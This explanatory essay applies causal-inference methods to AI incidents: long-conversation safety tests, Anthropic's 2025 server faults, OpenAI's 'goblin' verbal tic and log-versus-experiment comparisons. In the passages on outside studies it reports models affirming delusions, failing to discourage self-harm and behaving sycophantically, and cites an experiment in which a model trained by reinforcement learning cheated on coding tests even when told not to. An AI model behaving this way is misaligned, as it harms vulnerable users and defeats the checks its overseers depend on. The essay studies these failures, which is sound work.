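*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested safety by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. A new model answered each user message, with the original chatbot's replies left in the history. The main test used excerpts of up to 20 messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

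Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users to cause harm. The analysis controlled for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour, so copying those replies doesn't fully explain the results.

The self-harm result is less certain than it looks because it rests on at most 40 excerpts from six people. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of that size requires about 290 independent replies per group. The longer histories also came only from excerpts with at least 350 earlier messages, so the two rates describe different sets of excerpts. Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis using the same set of excerpts throughout for delusional replies and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm.

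*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto et al., 2026) found that a long conversation history can make some models riskier and others safer. The researchers gave five models the same test prompts after 0, 50 or 116 turns of one conversation, in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety, each from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12, and Gemini 3 Pro's also rose significantly. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47, and GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score also rose.

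The results may differ partly because the conversations started with different amounts of history. With no history, a model may not detect that a strange question comes from someone in crisis, but 50 turns would make this obvious. Moore and colleagues usually started with some history, so further messages may have added pressure without much new information. The models and conversations also differed. Nicholls and colleagues tested only 12 prompts at all three lengths, with one reply for nearly every combination.

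#### Separating length from pressure

Both tests lengthened a troubled conversation, so content changed along with length. Nicholls and colleagues say length alone can't explain their results, and think an equally long but unremarkable conversation would be unlikely to do the same harm.

Tests with hostile users have a similar limitation. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, median safety scores fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns. Three turns is a short conversation, so persistent or cleverly worded requests are a more likely explanation than length. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) attributed the decline it found to longer dialogues combined with escalating attacks. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) kept the harmful goal fixed and also found a decline, which it attributed to persistence rather than the number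 of turns alone.

A better test would end every conversation with the same disclosure of suicidal thoughts and the same request. Researchers would randomly assign the earlier part to be 10 or 200 turns of either ordinary chat or increasingly delusional talk. Comparing the model's responses after 10 and 200 turns of ordinary chat would show the effect of length without the delusional talk. Another version could put the disclosure near the beginning, to test whether the model still takes it into account 200 turns later.

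Such a test would still leave out users' reactions, because in a fixed script nobody leaves after a bad answer or becomes more attached after a flattering one. The script also includes earlier replies that the model might never have written. Results from a programming interface may not apply to the product either. Nicholls and colleagues note that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit based on 56 conversations of 20 turns each, found differences between ChatGPT's programming interface and its chat interface. Long-term trials with real people can capture more of users' reactions, although researchers can't ethically assign someone in crisis to a chatbot they expect to fail.

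## Overlapping changes: three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

A chatbot's answers can get worse even when its model, prompt and users stay the same, because the machines that run the model can fail. In August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in how its servers ran the model. The faults overlapped in time, as the changes to Claude Code did in 2026, so it was hard to tell from the dates of the complaints what had gone wrong. Users mostly got poor answers rather than dangerous ones, but an investigator would face the same difficulty if a server fault made a model ignore its safety training.

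### Three faults in one month

Anthropic sells access to Claude through its own service, the Claude API, and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to 1 million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across machines, sent many more short requests to these long-input servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests would probably go to the same server as the first. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

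Output corruption began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

An attempted repair exposed a compiler fault on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates). In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and had added a workaround. By August 2025 they believed they had found the cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between steps of the calculation, so they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler fault, which sometimes made a fast method for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

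| Fault | Models | Dates on the Claude API | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed from September 4 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Output corruption | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 for Opus, August 25 – September 2 for Sonnet 4 | None |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | None |

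Anthropic closed its public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 17, while it was still rolling out the routing fix on Bedrock.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and deploys them to a small group first. These evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may read the error message and correct it, so the task still counts as a success.

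Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model solves 80% of test tasks on healthy servers and 40% on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests reach faulty servers, the overall success rate falls only to 79.68%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 246,000 tasks in each run. A test on separate machines would miss a routing error. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

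User reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported as feedback. Engineers therefore often lacked the prompts they needed to reproduce a failure and had few ordinary conversations to compare with the reported ones.

### What identified each fault

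Output corruption left the most distinctive evidence. Few other faults would put Thai characters in an answer to an English question, and software can search for such characters without anyone reading the conversation. Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on September 2 and added tests for unexpected characters.

Engineers confirmed the compiler fault by reproducing it. They first observed it on Haiku 3.5 and eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. This was a small experiment in which only the hardware differed.

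The evidence for the other models was weaker. For Opus 3, Anthropic had user reports consistent with the fault. Engineers investigated Sonnet 4 extensively and never reproduced the fault, but they rolled back the change as a precaution.

Failing to reproduce this fault was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was unaffected. The fault occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the hardware processes together), and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Even under the right conditions, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts. Replaying a stored conversation works well for comparing model versions, but it is unreliable here because the replay doesn't recreate the other requests in the batch.

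Anthropic could have learned more from the rollback by reverting a randomly chosen half of the Sonnet 4 servers a day before the rest. A difference in complaint rates between the two halves would have been good evidence that the fault affected Sonnet 4, even if no one could reproduce it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it eventually found the routing error. It says users' examples and descriptions helped isolate the problems in general, and admits that it didn't immediately connect a spike in complaints on August 29 to the load-balancing change.

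### The value of recording the server

An investigator could have found the routing error much faster if a log had shown which type of server answered each request. If users complained about 1% of requests on healthy servers and 5% on faulty ones, sending 0.8% of traffic to the faulty servers would raise the overall complaint rate from 1% to 1.032%. Detecting that rise would take about 1.5 million requests before the fault and as many after it, by the standard sample-size formula.

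If the log records the server type, the analyst can compare the 5% and 1% rates directly, which takes about 280 requests per group. Even if faulty servers received only 0.8% of traffic, about 35,000 requests would include 280 that went to them.

The same figures help explain why the problem was much easier to see at the end of August. With 16% of traffic affected, the overall complaint rate would be 1.64%, and detecting the rise would take only about 5,000 requests per period.

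The analyst needs only the server type for each complaint and each type's share of all traffic to make this comparison, so nobody has to read a conversation. In the example, faulty servers handle 0.8% of requests but account for 3.9% of complaints. As in a case-control study, the analyst can calculate the fivefold difference in risk from those two shares.

The analyst should compare only short requests, because long ones are meant for the long-input servers and may attract more complaints on any server. Because routing is sticky, many of the requests on a faulty server also come from the same few people. If each user sends 20 requests, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample rises from 280 to about 815 requests per group, or about 41 users.

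In August 2025, nobody knew that server type was the field to check. If engineers had tested 1,000 fields and settings at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would have looked suspicious by chance. A threshold strict enough to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% would raise the number of requests needed per group from 280 to about 860. A company with a lot of traffic easily has that many, but the search can find the cause only if the company recorded the right field.

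### Comparing before and after

When the log doesn't record the exposure, an analyst can use the date of each change instead. An interrupted time series compares an outcome after a change with what the earlier trend would predict. For a change on day *T*, a common version is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ,

where Yₜ is the complaint rate on day *t*, Dₜ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and eₜ is random variation. The coefficient β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden jump and β₃ is the change in slope. The analyst has to assume that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affected complaints from day *T*.

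The output corruption and the compiler fault began within about a day of each other. If they began on the same day, Dₜ would be identical for both, and no regression on dates could separate their effects. A regression could separate them if they began a day apart, but only by relying on one day of complaints.

The method would also mislead an analyst about the routing error. With the rates above, complaints rise by only 0.03 percentage points on August 5, then jump at the end of the month. The analyst would probably blame the load-balancing change of August 29. Because the large effect required both the error and the change, reversing the change would have reduced the damage but left the original error in place. Similarly, failures from the compiler fault appeared after engineers removed the workaround, but the underlying defect was older.

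Sticky routing can make the break in the series less sharp. People already assigned to a healthy server may stay there after a load-balancing change, so exposure increases gradually as new conversations start. This may be one reason the worst hour came two days after the change. After a fix, earlier bad replies remain in the conversation and can affect what a healthy server writes next.

### Comparing platforms

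Complaints can also rise for reasons unrelated to the servers, such as news coverage of the problem. A difference-in-differences analysis allows for this by subtracting the change in a group that the fault didn't reach. Bedrock and Vertex AI could serve as that group for the faults of late August. With invented complaint rates, the calculation would be:

| | Before August 25 | August 25–28 | Change |
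|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 1.0% | 1.6% | +0.6 points |
| Third-party platform | 0.7% | 0.9% | +0.2 points |
| Difference | | | 0.4 points |

The two platforms can start with different complaint rates. The key assumption, known as parallel trends, is that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the faults. An analyst can check whether the rates moved together in earlier weeks, but they could still have diverged later even without the faults. For instance, news about the Claude API might make its users complain more than Bedrock's.

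The estimate of 0.4 points includes the effects of everything that changed only on the Claude API. Output corruption and the compiler fault did not affect the other platforms, so the estimate combines their effects with that of any increase in misrouting. Bedrock also had some misrouting, but at 0.18% of requests it would add less than 0.01 points to the complaint rate.

Separating the results by model would help, because Anthropic linked Opus 4.1 only to output corruption and Haiku 3.5 only to the compiler fault. Comparing each of these models with the same model on another platform would estimate the effect of a single fault. For Sonnet 4, all three faults may have overlapped until September 2. Subtracting the effects found on the other two models from Sonnet 4's results would be unreliable, because the compiler fault depended on the model's configuration.

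Sticky routing also weakens the platform comparison, because a few heavy users with many bad answers can noticeably move the average. The analyst should again account for the similarity of requests from the same user or server.

### How well programs find root causes

Automated root-cause analysis uses software to search telemetry for the component that caused a failure. Researchers usually test it by deliberately introducing faults into microservices (applications made of many small programs that call one another), so that they know the true cause.

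Picking the component with the most abnormal readings can miss the faulty one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, studied 136 incidents in a banking system. A standard filter flagged any reading more than three standard deviations from its average over the previous few minutes. The faulty component was among those flagged in 99% of incident windows, but it had the largest anomaly in only 8%.

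Routine activity explains much of that gap. One memory reading rose and fell every five minutes as the software cleared unused data, and the filter flagged it in 97% of fault-free windows. Calculating the average and spread from the whole fault-free period cut that rate to 4%. When the researchers also ranked components by how rarely their readings looked abnormal in normal operation, the top candidate was correct in about two-thirds of incidents.

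Language models can still fail to diagnose incidents when the evidence they receive is poorly selected. Given the standard filter's output, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave fully correct answers for only about 10.5% of incidents across three systems. A fully correct answer could require the faulty component and the type and time of the fault.

Models do much better when they can examine the data themselves and only have to name the component. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, compared methods on 90 incidents from eight public datasets:

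| Method | Correct first answer |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 5.5% |
| Statistical and causal methods | 6% to 39% |
| Published language-model agents, three mid-tier models | 16% to 53% |
| Simple set-ups, same three models | 65% to 77% |
| Best single run, GPT-6.1 Sol with the coding agent Codex | 88.9% |

The published agents follow procedures that partly determine what the model examines, and these procedures sometimes skip the decisive evidence. In one case, an inventory service stopped receiving requests but reported no errors, while the cart service that called it reported many. Two statistical methods looked only for readings that rose, so they ranked the inventory service's falling request count near the bottom of 373 readings. One agent, whose procedure did not include checking the logs, blamed the cart service. Simpler set-ups found the cart service's "connection refused" messages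 and traced them to the inventory service.

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues classified failures from 1,675 agent runs with five models into 12 types. Bi and colleagues cite this as evidence that recurring errors come from the agents' shared design rather than the model.

These scores may not carry over to an incident like Anthropic's. Bi and colleagues excluded cases with several faults, an abnormal period beforehand or no detectable evidence in the telemetry, which is reasonable for a benchmark that needs a clear answer. But Sonnet 4 had overlapping faults, and the routing error had already made the period before August 25 abnormal.

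The common rule that the earliest anomaly is the cause can also fail when faults overlap. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) removed this rule from an agent's instructions, and the number of cases it solved rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. The agent solved 11 new cases and failed 3 that it had solved before. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. They suggest that readings at the start of a window are often still abnormal because of the previous fault, though they haven't tested this explanation. At Anthropic, the same rule could have led investigators to blame the routing error of August 5 for the Thai characters of August 25.

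A correct answer may also be partly a guess. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases from two applications. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. An engineer deciding whether to roll back a change needs that evidence, because a wrong answer can sound as confident as a correct one.

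### When two lines rise together

In a 2026 conference talk, Alex Palcuie, an engineer who helps keep Claude running, described a recurring error (Palcuie, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*). Claude's servers cache calculations from earlier text so that they don't have to repeat them for each new token. If the cache fails, the servers suddenly have to process many prompts again. On the graphs, requests roughly double just as errors appear.

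The lost cache causes both the extra work and the errors, but Claude repeatedly concludes that demand has increased and recommends adding servers. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Adding the explanation to its instructions fixes this case, but Palcuie says Claude still confuses correlation with causation elsewhere. Counting new user requests separately from repeated internal work in the logs would make the mistake easier to catch.

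Palcuie finds Claude much better at gathering evidence. During a spike in errors on New Year's Eve, Claude found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It then traced those accounts to a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same period and concluded that the cause was fraud. Palcuie says a person on call would probably have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

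Anthropic also keeps a record of major changes across the company, and Claude can search it for changes made around the time of an incident. Palcuie treats the results as possible causes to investigate, and recommends trying a rollback if it is easy. If errors then fall, that is better evidence than the timing alone, provided nobody changes anything else at the same time.

### Causal diagrams from system logs

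Causal-discovery algorithms infer from data which variables affect which others. In principle, an engineer could use them to decide what to adjust for, but they have done badly on system telemetry. Gopal and Krishnan tested four, and all did worse than choosing the largest anomalies, even when the researchers specified which set of readings to use.

Markakis, Youngmann and colleagues (2024), in *From Logs to Causal Inference*, had similar trouble with a database. They recorded 96 runs under different settings and designed the test so that the memory setting affected both the number of parallel workers and query speed, which made memory a confounder. They converted the logs into 172 variables and tried 29 combinations of algorithms and options. Sixteen produced errors, six ran out of time and two returned empty diagrams. The other five returned unusable diagrams, including one that showed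 slow queries causing the memory setting.

Logs are difficult for these algorithms because they often record the same information in several ways, contain hundreds of variables, and are full of routine messages that make the interesting ones hard to find. Markakis and colleagues instead built a tool that asks an engineer about possible causal links, starting with those that would most change the estimated effect. The engineer only needs to fill in enough of the causal diagram to identify the confounders. In the database test, the tool needed two judgments to reach the correct estimate, compared with five for a method based on simple regressions and 11 for one that used the small language model GPT-4o mini.

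The tool also relies on the engineer to choose units that don't affect each other. Two programs on the same machine may not qualify, since one can slow the other down. Single requests didn't qualify in Anthropic's compiler fault either, because whether a request failed could depend on how many others the hardware was processing at the same time. Whole servers would be safer units, though load balancing can still shift work from one server to another.

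Markakis and colleagues answered each of the tool's questions correctly in their test because they had designed the experiment and knew the true diagram. Engineers in a real incident may not know the true diagram, so they may answer some questions incorrectly. In August 2025, for example, someone at Anthropic who considered the load-balancing change routine might have told the tool that the change had no effect on answer quality.

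## From logs to training data: why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins

Usage logs don't record how a model was rewarded in training, so a company that wants to trace a behaviour back to training has to combine its logs with its training records. OpenAI did this when its models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, a harmless habit. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select.

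The account rests on seven findings, and only one of them comes from an intervention:

| Finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 | Observation, before and after |
| Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Observation, among users who chose their personality |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Matched comparison, same task |
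| Mentions rose during training with and without the Nerdy prompt | Observation within training |
| GPT-5.5's training examples contained many creature words | Observation |
| Mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy | Intervention, with no control group reported |
| Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had Nerdy | Observation that tests the account |

### Where the goblins appeared

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. The check found that the use of both words had risen, with "gremlin" up 52%.

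Such counts can rise just because replies get longer, so *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting reply length as well.

OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a language blogger's post, dates the first "gremlin" in the blogger's chats to November 2024 and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The blogger wonders whether the models picked up the words from Tumblr and Reddit, where users call themselves goblins. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they suggest that the Nerdy reward amplified an existing habit, which would make sense because a reward can only reinforce words that a model already produces now and then.

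When GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, OpenAI found them concentrated among Nerdy users. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

everyone else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34,

so mentions per response were about 78 times as common under Nerdy. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

But users chose the personality, and people who like fantasy games may both pick Nerdy and ask about goblins. Suppose fantasy chats mention goblins 100 times as often as other chats, and make up 20% of Nerdy chats but 1% of the rest. Nerdy would then have about 10 times as many mentions per response even if the personality had no effect. Users' interests could plausibly explain part of the 78-fold difference, but explaining all of it would require fantasy chats to be at least 78 times as common among Nerdy users as among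 other users, which is hard to believe.

### Comparing answers to the same task

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it consistently gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

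This comparison isn't affected by which users choose the personality. Both answers respond to the same task, so a user's taste for fantasy can't explain why one scored higher.

The two answers can still differ in other ways. One that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word itself. The word would spread either way, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. But if the reward favours playfulness in general, filtering out mentions of creatures might only lead to another verbal tic. OpenAI could test this by changing "goblin" to "glitch" in the same answers and scoring them again.

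OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the average size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. A reward with no preference would favour creatures in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. If Codex had screened 20 such rewards, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did so. But OpenAI already suspected its personality training, which makes a fluke less likely.

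Even a slight advantage can matter because it compounds over many training updates. If each update raised the odds of a creature word by 1%, 200 updates would multiply those odds by about seven.

### Did the habit spread from one prompt to the rest?

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, so it doesn't directly explain why the models mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the behavior had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

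An analyst could draw the opposite conclusion from the same curves. Suppose mentions rose from 1% to 4% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. An analyst who used the answers without the prompt as a control group would see a fourfold rise in both groups and conclude that the reward had no effect. That conclusion assumes the reward can't affect the control group, which is doubtful here because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But the curves can't show that the reward caused either rise, because something else in training could have caused both.

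OpenAI describes one possible cause. Companies often train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Some of those examples come from earlier models, so answers that mention goblins can become training examples for the next model, which then produces more of them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

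An experiment prompted partly by the goblin case suggests that these recycled examples may have been important. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to imitate answers that mentioned goblins, always under one system prompt, then tested them under the same prompt and under different ones. After training under persona prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the same prompt but in only 0.4% under different ones. The gap was similar, at 61.9 percentage points, for a prompt that opened with the same line as OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

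The result changed when the models had first learned to mention goblins with no added system prompt. After further training under persona prompts, they mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under the same prompt and 68.0% under other prompts. The rate under other prompts was 46.4% after the first stage alone, so the persona training raised it by more than 20 points without using those prompts.

The effect of a reward limited to the Nerdy prompt might therefore have stayed mostly within that prompt if the model's default style had not already included goblins. But Zhao and colleagues' goblin models learned by imitation, and a reward may work differently. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model under a programmer prompt, and it learned to cheat on coding tests. It cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that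 told it not to cheat. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarded behaviour can spread well beyond the prompt used in training.

### Retiring the personality

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention helps separate the effect of the prompt from the interests of the users who chose it. If those interests explained the whole difference between Nerdy users and others, mentions would not have fallen. If former Nerdy users had instead seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, assuming the earlier shares held for this model.

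Users of the other personalities would be a good control group for anything else that changed at the same time, because retiring Nerdy should not have affected their rate of goblin mentions. OpenAI could also have retired Nerdy for a random half of its users first.

The retirement tested the effect of the prompt but not of the reward, because it did not undo any changes the reward had made to the model's weights. A prompt that asks for playful language and celebrates the strangeness of the world might lead even a model that had never received the Nerdy reward to mention goblins.

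GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, so goblins should have nearly disappeared if the prompt were their only source. Instead they became more common than in GPT-5.4. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Chatbot Arena, the voting site, also saw the habit in its own traffic. Arena gave the models no instruction about creatures, so ChatGPT's settings can't be the whole explanation.

The rise in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit was in the weights, but it doesn't show how it got there. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause. The Nerdy reward, the recycled examples and text from social media could each have contributed.

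### The missing training run

The most direct test would be to continue training one saved copy of a model with and without the Nerdy reward, keeping everything else the same. Researchers would repeat each version several times, because training runs differ by chance, and count mentions of goblins in answers given without the Nerdy prompt. Two more versions, trained without the recycled examples, would show whether the reward can spread the habit on its own. OpenAI reports no such experiment. Retraining a flagship model would be expensive, but a shorter run on a smaller model might be enough.

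OpenAI's repairs can't replace this test, because the company both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If later models mention goblins less often, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible. The filter should reduce these mentions whatever caused them.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. If Codex's later logs contained few mentions of goblins, that would show that the instruction worked, but the model could still have the underlying habit.

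Researchers may soon be able to measure training more precisely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. OpenAI's audit addressed the same question, but OpenAI published only the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures. The size of the advantage in each dataset would be a better guide to how fast the habit should have spread.

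### Why harmful behaviour is harder to trace

The goblin mentions were unusually easy to investigate. A text search finds every "goblin" without the errors a grader would make, although it can't distinguish a strange metaphor from a sensible answer about a fantasy game. Most mentions of frogs, for example, were legitimate. ChatGPT's logs also recorded the exposure, and OpenAI could later search its training outputs and their scores.

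People outside OpenAI had much less evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The post treated this and similar tests as evidence against a side effect of training on human feedback, and leaned toward coding personas as the explanation. But finding no goblins in ten replies is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, and none of the tests used the Nerdy prompt. The post also quoted a guess that was closer to what OpenAI found, that training had overemphasised some raters' fondness for goblins.

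Most of these advantages disappear for serious harms:

| What helped with goblins | Manipulation | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| A text search finds the outcome | Fails, because the same words can be manipulative or kind | Fails, because a clinician may need facts that aren't in the chat |
| Users and staff notice it | Often fails, because people may enjoy it | Often fails, because patients may not know the advice is wrong |
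| The log records the exposure | Partly fails if the cause is something the user revealed weeks earlier | Holds for a product setting, but not for a symptom the user left out |
| Training records contain matched answers | Partly fails, because manipulation may take many turns | Holds where tasks have a known correct answer |

Grading errors alone could have hidden the first clue. Suppose manipulation had been as common as goblin mentions, occurring in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy replies and 1 of every 10,000 others. If a grader caught 80% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, Nerdy would account for about 4% of the flags instead of 66.7%. That share would hardly stand out, since Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses.

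The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* also criticizes the reassuring reading of this case. It argues that people noticed the side effect only because it was the overuse of a single noun, and that most side effects of rewards will be subtler, such as a change in how a model frames ambiguous questions. Its guess that such side effects far outnumber the known cases is plausible, but it offers no data. It also treats the spread from the Nerdy reward as confirmed, which OpenAI's evidence does not establish.

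User complaints are an especially poor guide to harms that people like. In experiments that Wu and colleagues review, people who received validating advice became less willing to repair a conflict, but preferred the assistants that gave it. Company tests can also miss such harms, as OpenAI's did before it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

Wu and colleagues note that a test of ten models in medical conversations, in which users pushed back increasingly hard, ranked models differently from an earlier pushback test. An investigator could therefore trace the harm to a different training change depending on which test defined it.

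When a question has a correct answer, researchers can sometimes skip the logs and change the training themselves. In another study reviewed by Wu and colleagues, researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a company that relied on those benchmarks would have had no reason to look for a cause.

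## Logs against randomised experiments: a ChatGPT update, chatbot use and advertising

The best way to judge an analysis of logs is to run a randomised experiment on the same question and compare the answers. Advertising researchers have done this for hundreds of campaigns, and OpenAI and MIT have done something similar for emotional use of ChatGPT. In both cases the logs alone were often misleading. But experiments only measure the outcomes that someone chose in advance. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic model that had done well in tests on users.

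### Measuring the same campaigns twice

An advertiser could estimate how many sales an advert caused by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. On Facebook, this comparison is biased because people who spend more time on the site also tend to do more online, and because the company's software shows adverts to people who are likely to buy. This is the same problem as routing personal-advice chats to a new model, but many more variables affect who sees the advert.

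*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) studied 15 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the US in 2015. Facebook randomly put each targeted user in a test group, which could see the campaign, or a control group, which could not. Whenever the campaign won the auction to show an advert to someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The control group therefore saw what it would have seen if the campaign had never run.

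One retailer's campaign involved 25.5 million users. In the test group, 0.045% bought something, compared with 0.033% in the control group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. Only 37% of the test group actually saw an advert, so the effect on those people was about

0.012 / 0.37 = 0.033 points.

This step assumes that being in the test group has no effect on people who never see an advert. Among those who saw one, 0.079% bought something, so about 0.046% would have done so anyway. The extra purchases were 73% of those that would have happened anyway, a percentage known as the lift, with a 95% interval from 49% to 103%.

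Gordon and colleagues then imitated an advertiser with no experiment by discarding the control group and comparing people in the test group who had seen an advert with those who hadn't. The purchase rates were 0.079% and 0.025%, a lift of 216%. They report it as 316%, which is the ratio of the two rates. In another campaign, people who saw the adverts were 39% less likely to buy than those who didn't, but Gordon and colleagues made the same mistake and reported a lift of 61%.

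To reduce the bias, they adjusted for age, gender, census data, activity on Facebook and a composite score that Facebook calculates. Several of their methods use a propensity score, the estimated chance that someone with given characteristics would see the advert. Matching compares people with similar scores, and stratified regression runs a separate regression within each band of scores. The results for purchases in five of the campaigns were:

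| Campaign | Experiment | Matching on age and gender only | Propensity score matching | Stratified regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the retailer) | 73% | 222% | 95% | 74% |
| 5 | 450% | 511% | 316% | 301% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 3,414% | 1,710% | 1,656% |
| 11 | 8.6% | 275% | 7% | 2% |
| 15 | 2.4% | 26% | −13% | −14% |

Stratified regression seemed to work for the retailer's campaign but failed for others. Campaigns 9 and 15 had the same lift in the experiments, yet the method estimated a lift of 1,656% for one and a negative lift for the other, so an analyst couldn't correct the estimates by subtracting a standard amount of bias. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the adjusted estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three.

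Adding variables usually brought the estimates closer to the experimental results, but not always. In Campaign 5, the stratified regression estimate was 447% with only the basic Facebook variables, almost exactly the experimental result, but fell to 301% with the full set. Without the experiment, an analyst would not have known that the smaller set gave the better estimate.

The experiments have margins of error too, so a small gap between an experiment's result and the estimate from logs could be due to chance. The experimental interval for Campaign 5, for example, ran from 306% to 761%. But Campaign 9's ran only from −0.1% to 5%, so chance can't explain the log-based estimate of 1,656%.

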